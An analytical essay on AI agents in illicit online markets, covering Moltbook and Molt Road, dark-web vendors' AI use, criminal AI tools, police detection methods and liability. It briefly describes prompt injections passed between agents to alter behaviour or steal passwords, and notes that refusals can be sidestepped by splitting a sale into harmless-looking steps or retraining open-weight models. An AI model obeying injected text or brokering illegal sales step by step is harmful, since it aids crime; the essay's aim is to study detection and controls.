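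*Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports one such message posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names and suggests that a few operators may have been running many agents. The repetition alone is weak evidence of this, because unrelated agents claiming the same token would post identical text. The same families of names also appeared in the paper's other analyses, which is better evidence. Li found a clearer case of apparent coordination, in which four accounts wrote about 32 per cent of all comments in the first part of the study, almost entirely on one day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

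Even agents that nobody was prompting were following instructions written by people. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that OpenClaw agents fetched a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and worked through it. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became an explicit step on the checklist. Of the 6.7 million comments in the study, 97.3 per cent received no upvotes and only 1,084 received a downvote.

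A marketplace for agents could have a complete rating system and still collect almost no useful ratings, unless its designers made rating mandatory, as many cryptomarkets already do for human buyers.

Illegal-sounding talk on Moltbook needs the same caution. Futurism reported that digital "drugs" had become popular among the bots, but these were prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text to change how another agent behaves. Prompt injections can be used to steal passwords, for example, but no actual drugs changed hands. No comparable study of Molt Road's accounts turned up. Its dozens of agents could have belonged to a handful of people, some of whom may have arranged the trades themselves.

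### Buyers' doubts on Dread

Evidence from an established illicit community is more relevant, even when the software is less autonomous. Dread is a Reddit-like dark-web forum where people discuss cryptomarkets and vendors advertise. It does not handle sales, so advertisers send buyers to other sites. Open Measures' *Increased AI Usage in Dark Web Markets*, published on 4 December 2026, reports that sellers have used AI to automate their operations and that some potential buyers have second-guessed purchases as a result.

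The article also describes a steady rise over the past year in advertisements for brand-name medicines and for peptides, unregulated products that some people buy as cheaper alternatives to commercial drugs. Advertisers often claimed their goods were lab-tested or came straight from the factory. One offered "nearly 100 kinds" of peptide. Buyers can rarely verify such claims, so an advertisement that looks machine-written gives them another reason to hesitate.

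The headline's claim that AI use "appears to be eroding" buyers' confidence is appropriately cautious. Forum posts can show that some people have doubts, but people who complain may buy anyway, and satisfied buyers have less reason to post. The growing number of advertisements is not evidence that sales are growing, or that AI is contributing to growth in advertisements or sales. Open Measures also sells the monitoring platform used in the research.

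Still, the doubts fit the theory that when records become easier to fake, buyers distrust honest ones as well as false ones. If the theory is right, AI may first make vetting harder on some cryptomarkets, before buyers have their own agents to help with it. A vendor who automates the shop is not using a broker, since the buyer still has to find the vendor and decide whether to trust them.

### What criminals use AI for in 2026

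Outside the drug trade, criminals mostly seem to use AI for particular tasks within crimes they already commit. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) describes new threat intelligence suggesting that they are sharing prompts, tools and access to existing models rather than building sophisticated AI themselves. They do this to commit familiar kinds of fraud on a larger scale.

Sophos' *AI in the underground*, a study of forum posts from 2026, reports similar findings. Sellers offered access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok through brokered keys, the codes that let software use a model. Others advertised voice bots for telephone fraud. Since January, the researchers had seen more offers to hire or work with people who could use AI on someone else's behalf. But only a limited number of criminals had added generative AI to their social engineering, which means tricking victims into handing over money or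 access. Many forum members were sceptical, and some worried that AI would take their work.

The closest thing to brokerage is AI-assisted search. *Cybercrime forums now sell victims' profiles, not just their passwords* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes a service that sells access to computers infected with data-stealing malware. Each listing describes the machine's apparent owner, workplace and valuable data. A buyer can ask in ordinary language for the kind of victim they want, then filter by country, operating system and price. Hudson Rock examined several of the listings and found the same machines in its own database.

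That check links the listings to real infected computers, which makes this better evidence than Hudson Rock's report on Molt Road. It does not show how many buyers there are or whether the descriptions are accurate. The service also searches only one seller's stock, much like a shop's search page, whereas an agent acting for the buyer would compare rival sellers. Even so, the case fits the expectation that AI will make searching easier for digital goods first.

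Leak Bazaar, a platform for stolen corporate data that Sophos found advertised in March, supposedly uses machine learning to sort large collections so that buyers can purchase only the parts they want. Sophos did not verify this. The person who announced the platform had written more than 400 posts over four years and received more than 600 positive reactions, and forum members apparently judged the product partly by that reputation.

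In *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that stolen keys power an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. The tool helps its user attack computers rather than find and bargain with a trading partner. The security company Bitsight, the source of that report, also found that criminal discussion of AI agents had risen by 67 per cent.

Counts of posts are easy to overinterpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* describes an analysis of Telegram channels, forums and underground markets by the security company Halcyon. Halcyon found a surge in posts mentioning AI-powered tools, but from a base of only 38 in one December. Growth from so small a base can look dramatic even when few people use the tools, and the same advertisement may appear in many places.

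Product names are also unreliable. The creator of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, shut it down in August 2023, but copycats still use the name, according to Rapid7. A buyer who relies on a famous name alone has no equivalent of a drug vendor's signed message to check, and may be paying for an ordinary model with a new label.

### No complete sale on record

None of these cases documents a brokering agent finding and vetting a seller and settling the terms of a real illicit sale.

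| Case | What someone confirmed | What remains unconfirmed | Steps by software in a real sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Darknet Shopper | Swiss authorities tested the delivered tablets | Nothing important | Random choice and payment |
| Molt Road | The site's listings and redesigns, in screenshots | Real goods, independent agents and the escrow fault | None shown |
| Vendors discussed on Dread | Open Measures observed AI use and buyers' doubts | Any effect on sales | Some of the vendor's work |
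| Searchable infected computers | Hudson Rock matched several listings to its own data | Number of sales and accuracy of descriptions | Help with finding a victim |
| AI hacking and fraud tools | Researchers saw the advertisements | How well most of the tools work | None shown |

A search of research papers found no documented case of an AI agent arranging a real illicit sale from start to finish. It returned only tests and discussions of possible harms, such as Marino and Juels's paper on agents with access to cryptocurrency. The search did not cover news archives or court records, where a real case would be more likely to appear.

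Even a thorough search could miss sales arranged by software agents, because nobody has much reason to report a successful one. A cryptomarket's pages record a buyer's pseudonym and rating, but not whether a person or a program chose the vendor. Police who arrest the buyer may find the drugs and the payment and never ask how the order was placed. Companies that run AI models may have the conversation in which the user gave the instructions, but they would not see conversations with an open-weight model running on the user's own computer.

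It is also early to expect court records of such cases. A vendor who began using an OpenClaw agent in January 2026 and lasted 19 months, the average in Joyce and Jofre's court files, would be arrested in August 2027, and the court documents would come later. Meta and OpenAI launched their personal agents only in September 2026.

If illicit sales involving software agents rarely become public, a search could find none even if many had taken place. Suppose, for illustration, that one sale in 100 becomes public and that a search would find every public case. The chance of finding nothing would be 82 per cent after 20 sales and still about 5 per cent after 300. Finding nothing would be very surprising only if there had been many more sales than that. The actual search was much narrower, so it cannot rule out even fairly regular use.

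A convincing case would need both a record showing that the agent chose the seller and agreed the terms, and proof that real goods or money changed hands. There is such proof for the Random Darknet Shopper, but the software exercised no judgement. Molt Road had records of trades, but no proof that the goods existed or that agents had made the decisions.

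## Which detection methods and controls still work when agents trade

Investigators may have had no way to notice if brokering agents have already arranged illicit sales. Most detection methods date from when a person wrote every listing, opened every account and answered every message. Methods that rely on a person's habits should lose much of their value once software does that work. Tracing money and goods should remain more useful, because an agent still has to pay and someone still has to post the parcel.

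### Linking accounts by writing and photographs

A vendor with accounts on several markets can look like several smaller vendors. Investigators want to link the accounts because a mistake on one may reveal who runs the others. *VendorLink* (Saxena, Van Dijck and colleagues, 2023) trained a language model to identify the vendor behind an advertisement from its title and description alone. The model picked up on vendors' habits, such as writing only in capitals.

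On advertisements from AlphaBay, Dream Market and the first Silk Road, the model picked the right account from nearly 3,900 about 90 per cent of the time. That is impressive with so many candidates, but the test was easier than a real investigation. The model had trained on other advertisements from the same vendors, and the test grouped vendors with fewer than 20 advertisements into a single class, "others". Saxena and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but vendors reuse templates, so a test advertisement could still closely resemble one from training.

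Linking two accounts is harder when their owners are unknown. The model can score how similar their advertisements are, but the study had no list of true aliases to check the scores against, so its error rate on this task is unknown. The model also confused vendors who sold similar goods, and it recognised some vendors whose style had changed a lot between markets only after it was retrained on their new advertisements.

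Linking vendors by their writing style will probably work much less well when an agent writes the listings. The vendor's own habits would mostly disappear from the text, so the method could miss more true links. It could also produce more false ones, because unrelated vendors using the same AI model might sound alike. Saxena and colleagues' data end in 2018, before vendors had such tools, so the size of the loss is unknown.

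Linking accounts by their photographs may keep working for longer. Vendors often photograph their own stock to prove that they have it, and in *You Are Your Photographs*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2018) used these pictures to link accounts on three markets. They split each vendor's photographs at random into two sets, and a neural network matched the sets with at least 97.5 per cent accuracy. Both sets could include pictures taken on the same table on the same afternoon, so accuracy would probably be lower for a vendor who kept two businesses separate. The system also found 715 previously unknown pairs of accounts across markets, which the researchers confirmed by hand and with outside evidence. These pairs were useful leads, but they do not show how many others the system missed.

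An agent can generate a convincing picture of a product, so a picture no longer proves that the vendor has the product. Photographs should therefore remain useful only where buyers insist on some proof of real stock rather than accepting generated images.

### Keys, prices and sales days

A shared PGP key looks like strong evidence that two accounts belong together, but anyone can copy a public key onto a page.

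Accounts that share a key may not belong to the same vendor. In 2017, Dutch police took control of at least a dozen accounts on Dream Market and posted their own key on all of them (Tai, Soska and Christin, 2019, *Adversarial Matching of Dark Net Market Vendor Accounts*). A program that linked accounts by key alone would have wrongly attributed them all to one vendor.

Tai and colleagues instead relied mainly on details that are hard to fake, such as which products sold, at what prices and on which days. They compared every pair among 22,163 accounts with at least one sale, about 245 million pairs. At the setting they chose, precision and recall were both around 80 per cent, so about one in five of the links was wrong and their program missed about one in five of the true ones. It did better on the accounts with the most sales. They estimated that 15,652 sellers ran the accounts and that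 12,155 of those sellers had only one account.

These error rates are probably too low for vendors who are trying to hide. The study had no record of which accounts truly belonged to the same seller, so it mostly assumed that accounts displaying the same key did. It therefore mostly tested vendors who made little effort to hide the link between their accounts.

Court records provided a tougher test. Of 195 people accused of selling on these markets, 12 had allegedly used more than one account, and the data covered seven of them. The program matched none of the seven at its main setting and one at a looser setting. Much weaker matches pointed to at least one other account for three more. The remaining three had kept their businesses too separate for the program to link. Seven cases are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they are closer to what police need than the thousands of openly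 shared keys.

Sales records should remain more useful for detection than writing, because an agent can write any listing but needs real orders to build a real sales history. An agent might also keep a vendor's accounts separate more consistently than a person would. But Tai and colleagues note that large groups of automated accounts tend to show regular patterns that a few human-run accounts do not. If a vendor used hundreds of agents, they could therefore be easier to spot as a group, although this would not reveal who owned them. Four Moltbook accounts stood out in a similar way, by commenting seconds apart.

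### Mapping networks and finding offers

Forum posts show who talks to whom, which could help police decide whom to investigate first. *Early warning signals for predicting cryptomarket vendor success* (2023) tested this by taking the top fifth of vendors by success and counting how many were also in the top fifth of all forum users on various measures. The best measure identified at most two-thirds of them, and fewer when used to predict future success. Chance would identify about 20 per cent, so forums contain useful information.

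The best measure, however, was a simple indicator of how much users engaged with topics, and measures of a user's position in the network did not consistently improve on it. The test also did not count false leads, and the top fifth of all users must include many people who sell little or nothing. Agents can easily post all day, so activity is likely to be one of the first signals to stop being useful. A network built from confirmed sales would be more reliable than one built from conversations.

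Police are also automating data collection. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web*, describes software from China's Criminal Investigation Police University that logs in to sites and downloads their contents, and a model trained to translate and assess Chinese-language material. These tools help investigators read more material, but investigators still have to work out who wrote it.

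On Telegram, the first problem is finding the offers, because advertisements are mixed with ordinary chat. In *A Bulletproof Business?*, Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier on 261 labelled messages to find offers of hosting, proxies, mail-sending systems and other services that criminals rent. They ran it on 1.1 million messages from 167 cybercriminal communities, and it flagged 207,244, or nearly 19 per cent.

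People who checked samples of the flagged messages found that 84 per cent were real infrastructure offers in the kind of community the classifier was trained on, and 78 per cent were elsewhere. They also found offers in five of 50 unflagged messages. If that share held for all unflagged messages, the classifier would have missed about 91,000 offers. A sample of 50 is far too small to rely on, and Ricaldi and colleagues warn against treating the result as an overall miss rate, but many offers could have gone undetected.

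The classifier also looked for claims meant to win buyers' trust. About 38 per cent of flagged messages described a service as "bulletproof", meaning that it would withstand complaints and takedowns. The classifier was right about this claim in 77 per cent of checked cases, but only 34 per cent of the time about payment security, which includes escrow. Payment security is the claim that matters most for the theory of trust between strangers, but the classifier's results on it are too unreliable to use.

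One community accounted for half of all the flagged messages, so Ricaldi and colleagues suggest that police could focus on a few places. This is sensible for monitoring but less convincing for closures, because message volume is not sales volume and half of the ten busiest advertisers already operated in more than one community.

Investigators should still be able to detect offers that agents write, because an advertisement must make clear to buyers what is for sale. They would need to update the classifier as the wording changed. But trust claims such as "guaranteed support" may soon be as uninformative to investigators as they are to buyers, because an agent can add them to every message with no extra effort.

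### Tracing payments

Bitcoin's ledger is public, so anyone can follow a payment from one address to the next. Attribution, or working out who or what an address belongs to, is harder. Companies such as Chainalysis sell this information to police and banks. In *Ghost Clusters*, Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025) compared Chainalysis's labels with the records of three seized services. Thomson Reuters gives the results for each service, rounded here.

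| Seized service | Addresses that Chainalysis identified | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| BestMixer, which obscured where coins came from | 25% | 0.01% |
| Hansa Market | 79% | 0.15% |
| Wall Street Market | 95% | 0.11% |

A label was almost always right, but the lack of a label meant little, especially for the mixer. Lubbertsen and colleagues also found that coverage changed over time, and that adding a second company's data made it hard to generalise the results. These error rates apply only to identifying services, and knowing that a payment went to Hansa does not reveal who sent it. To identify the sender, police usually need an exchange that has checked its customer's identity.

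An agent's Bitcoin payment leaves the same public record as a person's, so tracing payments should still work. Marino and Juels point out that it may be hard to tell from the blockchain whether an agent or a person made a payment. Police could therefore trace a sale without learning that an agent had brokered it.

The choice of currency probably affects detection more than the use of an agent does. *Extracting and Verifying Illicit Bitcoin Addresses from Underground Forum Discussions* (2026) confirmed 27,131 cryptocurrency addresses from forum posts, of which 88 per cent were Bitcoin. It could not confirm any addresses for Monero, a currency that hides its transaction history, so the 88 per cent figure does not measure how much criminals prefer Bitcoin to Monero.

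Reviews can also reveal payments. In *If You Like Me, Please Don't "Like" Me*, Schäfer, Müller and Armknecht (2022) used the times and values of reviewed orders to search for matching Bitcoin payments. They found addresses that probably belonged to 308 vendors on Cryptonia Market and 45 on Cannazon, though the matches are unconfirmed. The method relies on markets that pass each buyer's coins directly to the vendor.

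Agentic commerce could make this kind of matching easier. Under a standard like ERC-8004, a vendor's ratings would survive a takedown, but investigators would also have a permanent public record to compare with payments.

### Undercover buyers, human and artificial

An undercover purchase can give investigators a parcel to examine and a payment to follow. Schäfer and colleagues describe research by Chen and colleagues, who bought something on Wall Street Market and traced their payment through escrow and a mixing transaction. They identified the vendor's address by comparing amounts and times with the market's reviews. This one success shows that the method can work, but not how often it fails. Court cases can't show the failure rate either, because a purchase that leads nowhere seldom reaches court.

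Undercover purchases should still work when agents trade, because a vendor who wants good ratings has to send real goods to buyers, including any who work for the police. Like a human vendor, a vendor's agent would have no obvious way to tell police from other buyers.

Police could also use AI to chat with suspects undercover. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used language models this way on Telegram. Their system, LURE, searched for groups advertising paid sexual video chats, which the researchers treat as a common front for scams and blackmail. It identified 120 suspected providers in 98 groups and contacted 53 of them, posing as a curious customer and asking about prices and payment. It could also read text inside images, where providers put about 42 per cent of their payment details.

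Fifteen of the 53 providers never replied, eight broke off early, and 30 carried on normally and disclosed at least one way to pay. Yao and colleagues conclude that the model passed as human in more than 56 per cent of cases, or 79 per cent counting only the providers who replied.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A provider who suspects a bot may still send a price list, since doing so is easy and the bot's owner might pay. Conversations lasted a median of only three rounds, so few of them tested the disguise for long. The study also did not compare the bot with human investigators. The researchers reviewed every message before it was sent, which was the right precaution but means the study did not test an unsupervised undercover agent.

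Still, the model obtained 62 payment details, which investigators could try to trace. If vendors have agents handle their messages, police chatbots may be talking to those agents. Those conversations would reveal how a vendor takes payment but contain fewer of the personal slips that sometimes identify someone.

### Intercepting parcels

Customs officers look for drugs and weapons with scanners, dogs and information about senders. Seizure figures count only the parcels that officers found, so they can't show what share got through.

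Interception works much better when another method has already narrowed the search. Suppose that one parcel in 10,000 contains drugs, and that a scanner flags 90 per cent of those parcels and 1 per cent of the innocent ones. In a million parcels, it would flag 90 that contain drugs and about 10,000 that do not, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. If an undercover purchase had led police to a drop-off point where one parcel in ten contains drugs, about 91 per cent of the same scanner's alarms would be correct.

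Intercepting parcels is probably the detection method that agents weaken least. An agent can write the messages and create the accounts, but this does not change what is in the parcel or remove mistakes in packing and posting. Such mistakes first exposed 44 per cent of the vendors in Joyce and Jofre's cases where the lead is known. Interception does nothing against malware or stolen data, the trades that agents seem likely to change most.

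### False accusations, entrapment and privacy

Any method that links accounts can link the wrong ones. At its main setting, Tai and colleagues' program matched 12,320 pairs of accounts. If one in five of those matches were wrong, about 2,460 pairs would connect different people. The real number may be lower, because a manual check showed that in many apparent errors both accounts belonged to the same seller, who had a new key. Deuber, Ronge and Rückert (2022) also warn that cryptocurrency analysis always carries a risk of false positives, although police now use it routinely.

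Researchers usually reply that these results are leads, not proof. Saxena and colleagues "strongly discourage" police from using their similarity scores as evidence for investigation or prosecution. Tai and colleagues suggest a strict setting when a match could implicate someone in a crime, and a looser one when a person will review every lead. I think this answer is good only if the later checks are independent. A detective who already believes two accounts belong together may read weak evidence as confirmation. AI also makes it easier to imitate another vendor's style, so a stylistic match could point to the vendor being imitated.

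Under US entrapment law, police may offer someone the chance to commit a crime, but they may not persuade a person who was not already inclined to commit it. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction after government agents had spent more than two years sending him mailings that encouraged him to order illegal material.

An AI agent could send that kind of encouragement to thousands of people at once. The risk is smaller if it contacts only people who already advertise an illegal service, as LURE was meant to do. But the legal status of video chats is unclear in many countries, so some of the providers LURE contacted may not have been criminals.

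If the police and the suspect both use agents, a court would have to ask which side proposed the crime. A user might ask their agent for help with sleep, and a police agent might then steer that agent towards a controlled drug. The user's instructions would be the best evidence of what they wanted, and complete transcripts from both agents would show who first suggested the drug. Police who use agents should therefore have to keep the whole conversation, including failed attempts.

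Privacy is hardest to protect when a detection method works on everyone at once. Schäfer and colleagues' matching exposed the addresses of customers as well as vendors. Their method covers hundreds of vendors without contacting anyone, which weakens their argument that it added little risk because anyone could already find one vendor's address with a test purchase.

Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that others could adapt their method to connect people's accounts on ordinary public sites. They think misuse of the existing model is unlikely because dark-web language is so different, but this is a weak safeguard because their own study shows how to adapt a model to new markets. In a later thesis, *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*, Saxena (2026) proposes a structured questionnaire for the people who build and use such tools. It covers privacy, fairness, transparency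 and wider social effects, and gives each group specific responsibilities. The questionnaire can make investigators think about errors before they cause harm, but it can't by itself stop an agency that ignores the answers.

### Identity checks, payment screening and logs

Lawful agentic commerce offers controls that cryptomarkets never had, but most were designed mainly to protect an honest principal from an agent that makes mistakes or falls under someone else's control. Mao and colleagues, for example, recommend several layers of protection, including payment authorisation, decentralised identity and market-level safeguards. A criminal principal who authorises an illegal purchase within the agreed spending limit could pass many of these checks.

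Verifying whom an agent works for would help more. Riedl and Desai argue that an agent should disclose this so the seller can decide whether to deal with that person. In ordinary online shopping, much of this information already comes with the payment. A buyer whose verified name is on an order has good reason not to order drugs. But the control works only where sellers demand verification, and an illicit vendor would prefer not to have customers' names on file.

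Agent identifiers are weaker because they help link an agent's transactions but don't necessarily lead to a person. The registries in the ERC-8004 draft only keep records, so any spending limit would probably have to come from the wallet or payment company, although Mao and colleagues describe ERC-8004 as including spending limits and ways to revoke an agent's permission.

Payment companies can refuse a transaction, but they know more about the merchant and the amount than about the goods, so a drug vendor posing as a vitamin shop might look normal to them. With cryptocurrency, the main places to intervene are exchanges that check customers' identities. The issuers of some stablecoins can also freeze or confiscate funds, but Marino and Juels note that money launderers use stablecoins anyway, so these powers have limits. Freezing also requires someone to identify the right address first, so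 it is subject to the same gaps in coverage as payment tracing.

Transaction logs could be the most useful of these controls for investigators. Mao and colleagues describe a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange OKX in which a broker stores the state of each payment, gives it an identifier and checks the buyer's credentials. Such a log would record that a payment took place and which credentials authorised it, but might not record what the buyer received or what the principal had asked for. Investigators would need to combine it with the agent's records, which an AI company may hold if it hosts the model.

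Keeping all those records would expose a great deal about lawful shoppers. A reasonable compromise would be to keep detailed logs for a limited time and require a court order to read them, though criminals could wait out a short limit. Investigators also can't count on the protocols to deliver what they promise. OKX's escrow and dispute features, for example, were not yet available when Mao and colleagues surveyed the field.

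Marketplaces can check sellers as well as buyers. Since 2023, the US INFORM Consumers Act has required online marketplaces to collect and verify the identity of sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over 12 months. This makes it riskier to sell illegal goods on a lawful site, whether a person or an agent runs the shop. Cryptomarkets will ignore the law, so its main effect may be to keep illicit trade off the sites where consumer agents normally shop.

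### Refusals and open-weight models

An AI company can stop an AI broker before it contacts anyone, which no cryptomarket control could do. It does so mainly by training the model to refuse illegal requests. It is hard to say how often current models would refuse to broker an illegal sale, because the experiments with AI buyers and sellers used only lawful goods.

A refusal rate would also be easy to misread. A model may reliably refuse to buy heroin but agree to compare sellers' delivery records, because that step looks harmless without its context. A useful test would follow a sale from start to finish and record where the model stopped. The test should also include lawful purchases of medicines and chemicals, since a model that refuses everything suspicious would turn away many honest customers.

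A company that runs a model on its own computers can supplement the model's refusals by screening requests, noticing repeated attempts and closing accounts. Closing an account can matter as much as refusing a request. Suppose a model wrongly accepts one illegal request in 20. Someone who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, but if the company closed the account after the third attempt, the chance would be 14 per cent.

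None of this applies to an open-weight model. Once someone has downloaded the parameters, the developer can't see the requests, add a new filter or close an account. The model may still refuse because of its training, but its user can retrain it or run a version without that training. The hardware and skill this takes will deter some people. Those who rent hardware or use a hosted copy depend on a company that could set rules, although it may have less reason than the original developer to enforce them.

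The gap in ability between hosted and open-weight models probably gives only brief protection. If open-weight models stay about three months behind the best public models, as they appeared to be in December 2026, a brokering ability that first appears in a hosted model in December could be available without supervision by about March. The lag could be longer or shorter for searching, vetting and bargaining. Refusals by hosted models are still useful because many people will use whatever is easiest, but refusals will do less to stop organised sellers who can pay for expertise.

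### Who may be liable

Criminal law and the duties of companies matter more here than agency law, the body of rules about people who act for others. Agency law decides, for example, whether a principal must honour a deal that an agent made, but courts generally won't enforce a contract to buy illegal drugs.

Criminal liability is clearest for the user. Under US federal law, someone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it directly can be punished as if they had done it. A person who tells an agent to buy heroin should therefore gain little by arguing that the software placed the order. Riedl and Desai make the same point about principals in general, writing that a principal's authority "never supersedes the law".

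A user who asked for something lawful and got something illegal is harder to blame. Serious drug offences normally require knowledge or intent, so the user's liability would depend heavily on their instructions and any later approval. A user who saw the order and let it go ahead would be in a much weaker position than one who did not know about it until the police contacted them.

A developer is less directly involved in the sale. Criminal liability for helping someone else usually requires intent to help with the crime, which would be hard to prove against the maker of a general-purpose agent that failed to refuse, but easier to prove against someone who sold an agent specifically for buying drugs. Riedl and Desai think that courts might also hold developers liable for harm in civil cases if the developers hide that an agent is an AI or whom it works for, but this is not settled law. The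 developer of an open-weight model would have an additional defence, since it could not see or stop the particular use.

For marketplaces, the law distinguishes between running an illegal business and failing to prevent every illegal sale. Ross Ulbricht was convicted in 2015 for running Silk Road, although its vendors made most of the sales. eBay won a case brought by the jeweller Tiffany over counterfeit goods. Riedl and Desai attribute this to eBay's protection system, which cost almost $20 million a year and had 4,000 staff trained in trust and safety, 70 of them assigned to counterfeits. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a platform aids terrorism merely by failing to remove terrorists who use it. A marketplace for agents would face less legal risk if it could show similar efforts, and much more if it had a section for contraband.

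US businesses that transmit money must generally register, run anti-money-laundering programmes and report suspicious activity. A firm that unknowingly processes one payment for a drug sale would not normally be a party to the sale, but it could face penalties for failing in those duties. It is less clear whether the same rules cover someone who only publishes payment software, particularly if that person never controls the money.

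Several of these parties could be liable for the same sale, but police might not find any of them. Marino and Juels describe agents that run under pseudonyms on decentralised networks and may be impossible to identify or disable. The principal would be as guilty as someone who placed the order by hand, but police would still need a payment, a parcel or a careless message to identify them.
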